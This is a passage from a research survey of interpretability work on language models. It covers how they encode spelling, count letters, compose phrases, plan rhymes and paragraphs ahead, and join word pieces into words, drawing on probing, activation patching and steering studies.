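English spelling provides further clues, because one piece of a word limits what the next can contain. The letters "ck", for instance, rarely begin a word and usually follow a short vowel. Sato and Sasano cut all words into three-letter pieces, regardless of merge rules. The probe scored 80.3 per cent on pieces that follow another piece of the same word, and 50.1 per cent on pieces that begin a word.

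Some knowledge of letters also comes from meaning and grammar. "Slip", "slide" and "slope" start with the same letters and have related meanings, and "-ed" marks the past tense. When Sato and Sasano kept words with the same neighbouring letter from appearing in both the training and test sets, accuracy on whole words fell from 61.2 to between 57 and 58 per cent. Reducing words to their stems had a similar effect. Sato and Sasano did not remove web word lists and spelling guides from the training text. These models are small, and larger ones may learn more from such pages.

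Developers could also give models the letters directly. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, add a vector for each of the first 16 bytes of a token, b₁ to b₁₆, after rotating it by an amount that depends on its position:

embedding = ½ · [token vector + (1/α) · Σ rotate(vector for bᵢ, i)]

The constant α keeps the two terms at a similar size. Rabe and colleagues trained models with and without this change on the same data. On the test text, the improvement was worth about 8 per cent of the training compute. The largest models, with roughly 800 million parameters, also took a spelling test:

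| Task | Ordinary embeddings | Embeddings with spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write the word backwards | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The new embeddings contain every letter and its position, at least for tokens of up to 16 bytes, but the model still fails most of the time. In the reversal task, both versions consistently wrote the word forwards, such as "wheat" instead of "taehw". This supports Hiraoka and Inui's view that a model has to learn separately how to use information about letters in each task, though a larger model might learn to do so from the same embeddings.

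### Counting letters

Models became known for saying that "strawberry" contains two r's. A common explanation is that tokens hide the letters, but *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) shows that tokens need not prevent exact counting. If a word x consists of tokens z₁ to zₙ, the number of times a letter a occurs is the sum over the tokens:

#ₐ(x) = #ₐ(z₁) + … + #ₐ(zₙ)

GPT-4's tokenizer can split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", which have one, zero and two r's. A model that had learned the number of r's in each token would only need to add three numbers.

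Datta and colleagues found that small models often seem to encode how many times a letter appears in a word, even when they give the wrong number. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the correct answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3. The models had to answer immediately. Base models got about a third right, no better than guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Yet probes on the last token of the word recovered the correct count with over 80 per cent accuracy in most layers, including cases where the model answered wrongly.

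In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell below 80 per cent at the end of the prompt, where the model must answer. Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the answer through the layers and found that the last two layers lowered the probability of the correct count and favoured the model's habitual answer. Instruction-tuned and larger models showed the same pattern.

The gap between 80 and 33 per cent probably exaggerates how close the models came to the right answer. Each probe deals with a single letter, whereas the model has to work out from the question which letter to count. The probes were also trained on thousands of labelled examples. Words with three p's tend to be longer than words with one, so the probes may also have benefited from word length, as in Sato and Sasano's comparison.

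Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, reports a similar failure, not caused by the tokenizer, when small Llama and Qwen models count how often a word is repeated in a list. Linear probes recovered the count almost perfectly after every layer, but a feed-forward block about nine tenths of the way through the network replaced it with a fixed wrong answer. Switching the block off changed that answer, so the block causes the error. Probes could recover the count even after the first layer, perhaps partly because hidden states encode the length of the list.

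Newer open models do much better on single-token words. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, asked eight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters for the number of letters in a word, a slightly different task from counting how often one letter appears. Without written reasoning, the models were right for 97.7 per cent of single-token English words but only 46.2 per cent of words with six or more tokens. With written reasoning, the figures were 100 and 75 per cent. Some models ran in only one of the two modes, so part of this improvement may reflect differences between models.

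Words with more tokens are also longer, and length alone could explain the decline. Larni and colleagues' random strings help to separate the two factors because they match the English words in length but are split into more tokens, with an average of 1.9 letters per token compared with 3.2 for English. Across all tasks, 25 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. The problem is therefore more likely to be the number of letters in each token than the number of tokens. For example, Gemma4-31B receives the ten-letter word "undeclared" as "unde", "cl" and "ared", and it counted 11 letters.

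Written reasoning does not always help with tasks involving letters, even though writing out the letters turns them into separate tokens that the model can count one by one. When asked whether a string was a palindrome, with four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B was right 95.2 per cent of the time without reasoning and 88.6 per cent with it.

There seem to be no systematic letter-counting scores of this kind for the leading commercial models. Rabe and colleagues give examples from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly but made mistakes on variations of the question. A few examples can show that such errors occur, but not how often. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested frontier models systematically, but had them count items in a list rather than letters. One model counted exactly up to 317 items, apart from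 a few slips, and then failed abruptly. Another could count up to 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. Among 77 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, turning it on made no difference to the median model, although it multiplied token use by a median of 224. These results may not apply to letters inside tokens, because the items in a list are clearly separated.

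It is also becoming harder to measure how well a model counts without writing anything down. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that 29 open models still answered at length about a third of the time when told to show no working. They also report that flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off. A correct count from such a model may therefore depend on letters it wrote out first.

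### Predicting a phrase from its parts

For phrases, researchers can ask whether the vector for the whole follows from the vectors for its parts. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, tested this on 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists have divided into constituents. Their models were GPT-2 and three models of the BERT family, which read text in both directions and are not designed to write it. Each phrase x consists of a left part a and a right part b. The researchers ran a, b and x through the model separately and then tried to predict the vector for x from the other two. The best method was usually a weighted sum plus a constant vector:

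r(x) ≈ α₁ · r(a) + α₂ · r(b) + β

For BERT, the weights were 12 for the left part and 20 for the right, so the approximation for "green eggs and ham" was 12 times the vector for "green eggs" plus 20 times the vector for "and ham", plus β. Because the weights differ, swapping the parts changes the result, unlike in plain vector addition.

Liu and Neubig measured success by cosine similarity, and almost all the scores were very high. This means little in itself, because the vectors from these models point in similar directions, so even unrelated phrases look alike. As a control, they measured how far each prediction was from the vector of a random phrase and divided the error by that distance:

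error ratio = distance to the correct phrase / distance to a random phrase

A ratio well below 1 means the prediction is specific to the phrase. The weighted sum remained the best method in most cases after this correction. They also trained the probes on different amounts of data, from 0.005 per cent of the phrases to all of them. If a probe does well after a few examples, the pattern is probably present in the vectors, whereas a probe that needs a lot of data may be learning the pattern from that data.

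Some of the regularity may still be an artefact of averaging. In half of the settings, Liu and Neubig represented a phrase by the average of all its token vectors. This average is close to a weighted average of the averages for the phrase's parts, unless the words strongly affect each other's vectors. The other settings used the vector of a single token, which avoids this problem.

Idioms are a more revealing test of the method. The meaning of "devil's advocate" does not follow from "devil" and "advocate", so a model that represents the idiom's meaning should give it a vector that is hard to predict from its parts. Liu and Neubig paired idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, and three people rated how far the meaning of each of 1,001 phrases follows from its parts. These ratings largely did not match how predictable the models' vectors were. Vectors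 for names of people, places and organisations were harder to predict in almost every setting, as expected, but in some settings so were vectors for phrases like "the book". Predictable vectors are therefore poor evidence that a model distinguishes between phrases whose meaning follows from their parts and phrases whose meaning does not.

### Adjectives and nouns

In more recent models, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared hidden states with answers to questions. They used three datasets of adjective-noun phrases and compounds:

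- AddOne asks whether a sentence with an adjective implies the sentence without it. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but the arrest of an alleged thief does not imply the arrest of a thief.
- PLANE asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- CompComb, which Dhar and colleagues wrote themselves, has 45 sets of words such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". The model has to say which compound is closer in meaning to the noun.

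They tested a base model, its instruction-tuned version and a larger model from each of four families. The results varied widely. On AddOne, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 77.97 to 18.01 out of 100 after instruction tuning. On CompComb, CodeLlama-7B chose correctly 95.56 per cent of the time and Gemma-2-9B 45.19 per cent. On PLANE, no model scored above 43.

Linear probes, by contrast, predicted the correct answers to AddOne and PLANE better than a random baseline in all models, and usually did best in the middle layers. For CompComb, Dhar and colleagues compared hidden states directly and counted a success when, for example, "coat" was more similar to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat". These results were also above chance and changed little with model size or instruction tuning. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models encode how adjectives and nouns combine but do not reliably apply it.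 They note that their analysis does not show that the encoded information affects the answers.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. On PLANE, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, the score for giving the same answer to every question when half of the correct answers are "yes". On AddOne, three models all scored 78.49. Such scores suggest a fixed answer, like the Qwen models' tendency to answer 1, and are weak evidence about whether a model understood the phrases. The probes also had an advantage, because PLANE provides about 60,000 training examples from which a probe could learn which adjectives behave like "red" and which like "small", even if the model had never combined them with the noun. Comparing the probe's accuracy with random guessing does not rule this out. A stronger baseline would be a probe that receives only the separate embeddings of the adjective and the noun.

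In CompComb, similarity may reflect only shared topic. "Trenchcoat" and "coat" occur in similar texts, and a model could learn that without representing "trenchcoat" as a kind of coat.

### Merging the hidden states of a phrase

Probes only read hidden states. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, used an intervention called Constituent-Aware Pooling instead. At a chosen layer, they replace the hidden states of all tokens in a word or phrase with a single vector, and the remaining layers continue with the shorter sequence. If the constituent runs from token s to token e, one version takes the average:

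merged state = [h(s) + … + h(e)] / (e − s + 1)

Other versions use the sum, the largest value in each dimension, or only the last token's state. Aljaafari and colleagues reason that if a model already treats the constituent as one unit, the merger should not reduce its accuracy much. A large drop would suggest that the model still depends on the separate tokens.

The experiments tested GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters on material from WordNet, a dictionary database. In the main task, the model names the word that fits a definition, for example "dog" for a domesticated animal that barks. The other tasks ask for a synonym or a broader term. An automatic parser found the phrases. The loss is the share of a model's originally correct answers that become wrong after the merger. The table shows the losses on the definition task with averaging, for models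 without further training on the task.

| Depth of the merger | GPT-2 large, words | GPT-2 large, phrases | Qwen2.5-3B, words | Qwen2.5-3B, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 89.9% | 12.3% | 94.4% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 78.2% | 8.6% | 89.9% |
| 75% | 2.6% | 42.1% | 4.0% | 74.7% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 24.2% | 0.4% | 62.2% |

Merging phrases did far more damage than merging words, and the damage was greatest in early layers. For Gemma and Llama, it was so severe that Aljaafari and colleagues left out the detailed results for phrases. They conclude that models do not assemble phrases at any particular layer. They think training to predict the next token encourages a model to keep tokens separate and combine them gradually over many layers.

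The small losses from merging by word are weaker evidence than they appear, because most common words are already single tokens. In the definition task, merging by word shortened the sequences by only about 3 per cent in GPT-2 and Qwen, so it could do little damage. For synonyms, it shortened GPT-2 large's sequences by 27 per cent, and the model lost over 98 per cent of its correct answers when the merging took place near the start of the network. Words that the tokenizer splits are therefore better for studying how models join the pieces of a word.

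Averaging also produces vectors unlike any that arose in training, which could cause errors regardless of how the model represents phrases. Aljaafari and colleagues tested this on the definition task with models they had trained further on it. Rescaling the merged vectors to a normal length made little difference in most cases. They also compared merging tokens by word with merging random groups of tokens. At a quarter of the network's depth, GPT-2 large kept 92.3 per cent of its correct answers with merging by word and 37.0 per cent with random merging. For Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, the figures were 68.9 and 39.0 per cent. If the random groups were of similar number and size, this is evidence that word boundaries matter in these models. The control does not cover phrases, where the losses were largest.

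Merging a phrase's hidden states may cause a large loss even if the model represents the phrase. For example, the model might store a summary of "the clever poet" in the hidden state of "poet" and use the state of "clever" for other purposes, such as to record who is clever. Averaging the two states would damage both kinds of information. To find out whether the model represents "clever" as describing the poet, an experimenter would have to change that relation and leave the rest of the phrase intact.

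## Probes for words and paragraphs not yet written

A word that a model has not yet written has no hidden states, so researchers look for signs of it in the hidden states of earlier tokens.

### Predicting a token several steps ahead

In the basic design, a researcher lets a model write, saves the hidden states, and trains a probe to predict the token k places ahead. Ma and Rui (2026) used linear probes for this in *Where's the Plan?*. As a negative control, they had three models continue 1,200 passages of ordinary text. The probes became less accurate as k grew. At eight tokens ahead, their accuracy in every layer of all three models overlapped with that of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A linear probe trained on 1,000 passages may miss information stored in a more complicated form, but the result suggests that models don't generally represent particular words that far ahead.

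Ordinary training scores only the next token, so it gives language models little direct reason to represent later ones. *LightMTP* (2026) examines models trained to predict several tokens at once. At the model size tested, probes on their last layer were generally better at predicting tokens two or more places ahead than probes on models trained only on the next token, but worse at predicting the next one.

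The main problem with these probes is that the text so far may make a later word predictable even if the model has no plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes "0, 2, 4, 6" and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. Researchers can compare the probe with a predictor that sees only the text, but this shows only whether the information is easier to read from the hidden state than from the text. The model computes every hidden state from the text, so anything a probe finds there could in principle be worked out from the text as well.

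Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by its effects. A model plans a word if it has an internal representation of the word that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write the word two or more tokens later.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as early as "Texas". If removing that representation stopped the model from writing "Austin", the representation would meet the first condition. It would probably not meet the second, because "is" comes next whatever the capital is called.

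To choose correctly between "a" and "an", a model has to take account of the very next word, which it has not yet written. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that, in late layers, a probe on the hidden state from which the model predicts the article included the word after the article in its top five predictions about 90 per cent of the time. The probe did much worse on randomly chosen tokens.

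Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters use this information. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a feed-forward network's computation as a few active "features", each ideally responding to one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active at the last word of "Someone who handles financial records is". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases where a model had wrongly predicted "a". The edits had almost no effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because models predict the more common article by default.

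Hanna and Ameisen found the same mechanism in sentences about how many dogs are left, where the number determines whether "is" or "are" comes before it. This is their reply to the possible objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. Smaller models often worked out the number correctly but did not adjust the earlier verb to fit, and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

### A rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

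In rhyming couplets, more words separate a plan from its target. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether the model had planned the rhyme or looked for one only at the end of the second line, they used a type of transcoder with 30 million features and traced which features had contributed to "rabbit".

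The trace led back to the line break, before the first word of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by editing the features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the model could end the line with "green", which does not rhyme. This edit worked at the line break but not at any other token they tried.

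The words in between also changed, which is evidence of backward planning. The "rabbit" features had contributed to the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model dropped the comparison and wrote a line that led to "habit".

In 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the added word, "rabbit" or "green", 70 per cent of the time. That figure measures only the last word, and the published examples vary in how well the rest of the line leads up to it. When "rabbit" was added in a poem about books, the model described pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit". When "green" was added in a poem about a bot, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where the last word looks tacked on.

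Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some of these features, or the model does not always plan. They also report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment because the model's hidden states are not public.

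### Does the rhyme shape the line?

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3, using 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 per cent of them with a perfect rhyme, but its features behaved differently, showing little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending directed attention back to the end of the first line, and the model retrieved the sound it had to match.

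They then weakened the features for the original sound and strengthened those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines written under this edit and from the original lines, and had the edited models complete both. The models produced the new rhyme about equally often for both sets, so the new lines did not make that rhyme any more likely than the original lines did. Without the edit, the models completed the new lines with the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time.

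Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They tested 23 open models and call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present from 1 billion parameters. Their intervention adds a steering vector to the hidden state of a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it:

steering vector = 1.5 · (average state for the target rhyme − average state for the original rhyme)

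The test for backward planning gave the model the second line of a couplet, without the first line or the final word, and had the model complete it. If the model had planned to rhyme with "trick" when it wrote "And stood for years, enduring every", it should complete that fragment with "trick" more often than chance. All the models passed this test. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme favoured that rhyme about as strongly as unsteered lines favoured the original one.

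Both papers tested Qwen3, so the choice of models can't explain their disagreement, but their tests differ. A line passes Maar and colleagues' test if it favours the rhyme more than chance, and the last few words may be enough for that, since "in the" already makes "night" more likely. Hanna and Ameisen also found some preparation of this kind, such as a "night" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night". In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads, which mattered mainly towards the end of the line. Both sets of results are compatible with a model that retrieves the rhyme shortly before using it and then sets up a short phrase.

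Subject matter may also raise the scores. First lines ending in "pain" are probably about different things from those ending in "wing", and the second line usually stays on the same subject. This could make some last words more likely even if the model has not planned the rhyme.

A similar difference explains the results for "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues found that steering shifted the choice of article in the right direction in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen measured how often models chose "an" correctly without steering, and only the 14-billion-parameter model did so reliably.

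### The line break in fourteen models

Steering at the last word of the first line can work even if the model has no plan. That word sets the sound to match, so changing its hidden state has much the same effect as changing the word. The model might not use that sound until the end of the second line. A line break has no sound of its own, so steering there is a better test for a plan. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

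Ma and Rui applied probes to the hidden state at the line break in 14 models. The probes predicted the rhyming word, which came eight tokens later on average, far better than they had predicted words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. In the largest model of each family, they also predicted the rhyming word better from the line break than from the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, this advantage rose from 0.11 for the smallest model to 0.38 for the largest.

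The comparison with ordinary text shows that rhymes are a special case, but the rhyming word may still be predictable from the text alone. Ordinary text rarely contains a word like "fright" that narrows a later word to a few candidates. If attention simply copies information about "fright" to the line break, a probe can learn that "night" often follows. Ma and Rui acknowledged this possibility, so they used activation patching.

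They used pairs of prompts whose first lines were identical except for the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied hidden states from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the model rhymed with "fear" instead. One successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the states in all layers. Each figure is based on 100 samples.

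| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
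| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma 3 27B is the only model in which the line break had a substantial effect. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect came from the last word until about layer 30 and then from the line break, where it peaked at 63 per cent at layer 33. Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Patching only their contribution changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of samples, while patching random sets of heads had no effect.

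In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B, a probe can predict the rhyme from the hidden states at the line break, but replacing those states barely changes the output. The models seem to use the earlier rhyme word directly instead. With probes alone, Ma and Rui would have wrongly concluded that both models use a plan stored at the line break.

The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and in Gemma 3 27B the effect at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across pairs. The prompts also supplied the first three words of the second line, so the results can't show whether the rhyme influences how the line begins. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model normally reads the information at the line break or responds to it only when an experimenter inserts it.

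Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break, since Llama 3 70B does not and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B does. The type of intervention doesn't explain it either, because Ma and Rui found the same pattern when they repeated the test with steering vectors on the largest model of each family. Tokenization can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 3 gives the comma and the line break separate tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models use the same tokens as the 27-billion-parameter model and show no effect. Something else about the architecture or training must be involved. The Gemma interventions also replaced only one rhyming sound with another. The evidence that a model can represent a particular word throughout a line comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

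### How far ahead, and how many alternatives

The task clearly matters. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers on artificial tasks and measured how much the hidden states computed before the first output token had in common with those behind each later token. They trained a separate network to sort groups of hidden states into a limited number of types. If A is the type for all the states before the output and B the type for the state that determines a later token, their mutual information is:

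I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of types. It is zero if knowing A gives no information about B, and grows as B becomes easier to predict from A. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use it only to compare values within an experiment, not as a direct measure of planning.

In one task, models continued strings that followed an invented grammar. The mutual information was highest for the first new token and fell to about a fifth of that by the tenth. In another task, models read a list of connections between numbered points and wrote a path of four or six points from a fixed start to a fixed goal. In this task, the mutual information stayed high for later points. For short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first, a pattern that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare to working backwards from the goal. Training the models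 to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

The path puzzles also tested whether the model represented alternatives to the path it wrote. Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. For short paths, the model's states before the output shared 7.6 times as much information with the unwritten correct path as with the decoy. For long paths, the ratio was 1.45, and the model solved 60 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 92 per cent for short paths.

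This method doesn't train a probe on the correct answers, so no probe can learn the task by itself. But the input text can still explain the result, because its list of connections determines which paths are correct. Hidden states that encode the connections will therefore carry information about both correct paths, even if the model never computed the second one.

### The next paragraph and the next event

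Other experiments look for plans for larger units of text, which may specify a topic rather than particular words. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write texts of several paragraphs and recorded its hidden states at each paragraph break. They tried to recover the next paragraph from these states in two ways. The first copies the states into a run with an otherwise blank prompt and lets the model write. The second uses a linear map to convert the states into a vector that another program, SONAR, can decode into text.

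They compared the results with the paragraph the model had written. In the table, similarity is the cosine between vectors that represent the meaning of the texts. A language model judged how well the texts matched in subject and detail.

| How the paragraph was produced | Similarity | Subject related or closer | At least moderate match in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states copied to a blank prompt | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
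| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| New run with the full preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

A blank prompt alone gave a similarity of 0.20. Adding the first five tokens of the real paragraph raised this to 0.50, so Pochinkov and colleagues estimate that the hidden states carry about as much information about the coming text as its first five tokens do.

In the last row of the table, a new run given only the preceding text matched the subject almost every time, so the subject of the next paragraph is highly predictable from what the model has already read and written. A decoder could guess it from a hidden state that records what the document is about, even if that state contained no representation of the next paragraph. Matches in detail are harder to explain this way, but they were much rarer.

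Pochinkov and colleagues reduced this problem by asking Gemma 2 9B for two paragraphs on unrelated subjects, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. They copied the hidden states of single tokens to a blank prompt and measured how similar the resulting text was to the second paragraph. The average similarity was 0.12 for tokens before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model plans a paragraph just as it reaches that paragraph. The method could miss an earlier plan, though, because a state copied from the middle of a sentence tends to produce the rest of that sentence.

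They also tried to recover an outline of the whole text from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The recovered outlines matched the general subject in a little over half of cases but got few details right. The prompts named the topics to cover, so this doesn't settle whether a model free to choose its topic commits to one before it starts to write, as Asvin G. and Lindsey suggested.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) included the comparison with text that the paragraph experiments lacked. They had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each, using only the prompt "Write a long story". A language model marked the main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world. An event could have more than one label. The researchers used a probe to predict the labels of later events from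 the hidden state at the end of each event.

In all four models, the probes did better than a constant guess for at least the next four events. Jung and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe on vectors that another model, Gemini Embedding 2, had computed from the story so far. The hidden states gave significantly better predictions than both main text-based predictors only for the next event. Their advantage was 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision, a score that runs from 0 to 1. For later events, the probes may reflect only what kind of story it is. Even for the next event, the advantage could come from the model's predictions for the next few words.

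Jung and colleagues also pushed the hidden states of OLMo 3.1 32B towards or away from "change between characters" at every token. At the two highest strengths, the share of such events rose or fell as intended, though the stories got somewhat worse. A smaller trial with Gemma 4 31B failed, although its next events were the easiest to predict. The OLMo result doesn't show that the model plans events in advance, since a push applied at every token could affect each sentence as the model writes it.

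### Separating a plan from a readable future

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three claims that these experiments can support. A hidden state may contain information about a possible future, the model may be computing that future, and the information may influence what the model does. Evidence for one does not establish the next. Sion proposes four types of comparison:

- Change the future that the hidden state is supposed to represent, keep everything else as constant as possible, and check that the decoded content changes too.
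- Compare the probe with simpler ways to reconstruct the answer, for example from the prompt or from the model's choice.
- Vary how much the task requires the model to search ahead, and look for matching changes in the hidden states.
- Edit the representation and check that the output changes as predicted.

The first two concern content, the third concerns computation, and the fourth concerns influence. The rhyme interventions belong to the fourth type, and Jung and colleagues' text-based predictors belong to the second. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' comparison of tasks comes closest to the third, but grammar strings and path puzzles differ in many ways besides whether they require search. Hanna and Ameisen's second condition adds to the fourth the requirement that the model use the representation to prepare the words leading up to the planned one. An edit that changes only the last word of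 a line shows that the representation has an influence, but doesn't show that the model used it this way.

Sion's own experiments, which concern futures the model never writes, show how easily a probe can mislead in either direction. Gemma 4 31B read rules that led from state to state along two branches, with rewards at the ends, and had to answer with only "A" or "B". The experiments tested whether its hidden state just before the answer encoded the branch it was about to reject.

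The first probe had to identify a state on the rejected branch from six candidates, and a pair of puzzles counted as a success only if the probe was right on both. It succeeded on 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs, about the rate expected by chance, while a predictor that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5 per cent. This failure is weak evidence about the model, because the same probe could not reliably identify even states named explicitly in the prompt.

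An improved probe reached 68.8 per cent on the development data. But only two states were possible at that point in the puzzle, one on each branch. A predictor that identified the state on the selected branch and then chose the other reached 81.8 per cent. The improved probe could have used the same method, without reading anything about the rejected branch.

Sion then redesigned the puzzles to block this shortcut. The rejected branch now split into two paths, only one of which led to a reward. The puzzles came in pairs that differed in which path was rewarded, but the model's choice and the hidden states for the two candidate names were identical within each pair. A predictor that used only the choice and those hidden states would give the same answer for both puzzles in a pair, so it could be right on at most half of the puzzles.

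The probe's accuracy on the rejected branch was 52.1 per cent, not significantly above half (p = 0.18). This time it passed two sensitivity checks, one of which was predicting the continuation of the chosen branch, where it was 75.6 per cent accurate. Accuracy on the rejected branch rose to 70.3 per cent when the rules that differed came earlier in the prompt, which allowed the hidden states for the candidate names to differ too. The probe may then have been detecting how the model had processed the rules, rather than any comparison of possible continuations before it answered.

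Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did find information about paths their models had not written. Their models were small and trained on the puzzles, and the unused path was also a correct answer. In Sion's puzzles, the unused branch was the worse option, and the model could answer correctly without working out every step of it. The task, the model or the stricter controls could explain the different results, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which.

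## How word pieces are joined into words

Researchers have also used interventions to study single words. A model that receives "Colosseum" as four tokens can still answer questions about the building, so it must combine the pieces somewhere in its layers. This process is called detokenization. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2022. One of their examples was a set of neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which their model received as "Libert" and "arian". Nearly all the evidence comes from text supplied to models.

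### Comparing a split word with the whole word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied English words that the tokenizer stores as single tokens and split them artificially. "Table", for example, can enter the model as one token or as "ta" and "ble". The single token shows what the model normally computes for the word, which gives a standard for judging the split version. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between two hidden states:

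canonicity = cos(h_split, h_whole)

In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, h_split and h_whole are the hidden states at layer 30 of the last piece and the single token, respectively. The last piece is used because no earlier position has access to the whole word. Layers are counted from zero, so "layer 1" is the second layer.

Canonicity predicts whether the model's most likely next token after a split word is the same as after the whole word. The two tokens matched 78 per cent of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity (0.97 on average) and 24 per cent of the time in the lowest fifth (0.65 on average).

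Whether the pieces join into a word can depend on where the word is split. "Shown" has a canonicity of 0.96 when split into "sh" and "own", but 0.29 when split into "show" and "n". In the second case, the model's most likely continuation is "ights", as though "n" were the start of "nights". Similarly, "med" and "ian" join into "median" (0.92), but "media" and "n" do not (0.26). The pieces don't have to be meaningful, since neither "sh" nor "own" contributes to the meaning of "shown". Detokenization can therefore work by recognising a familiar sequence, which is less than the principle of compositionality requires. These examples are extreme, so they don't show that splitting words at meaningful boundaries generally causes failure.

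### Pairs that share a piece

To find out which components join the pieces, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching on pairs of split words. In each pair, one word came together well, the other did not, and the two shared a piece:

| Shared piece | Successful split | Failed split |
|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) |

They ran both words through the model, copied the output of one component at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run, and let the failed run finish. If the copied output carries what the model needs to form "poor", the run that received "err" and "or" should end up close to "poor". With s as the similarity to the whole word from the successful run, they calculated:

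gap closed = (s_patched − s_failed) / (s_successful − s_failed)

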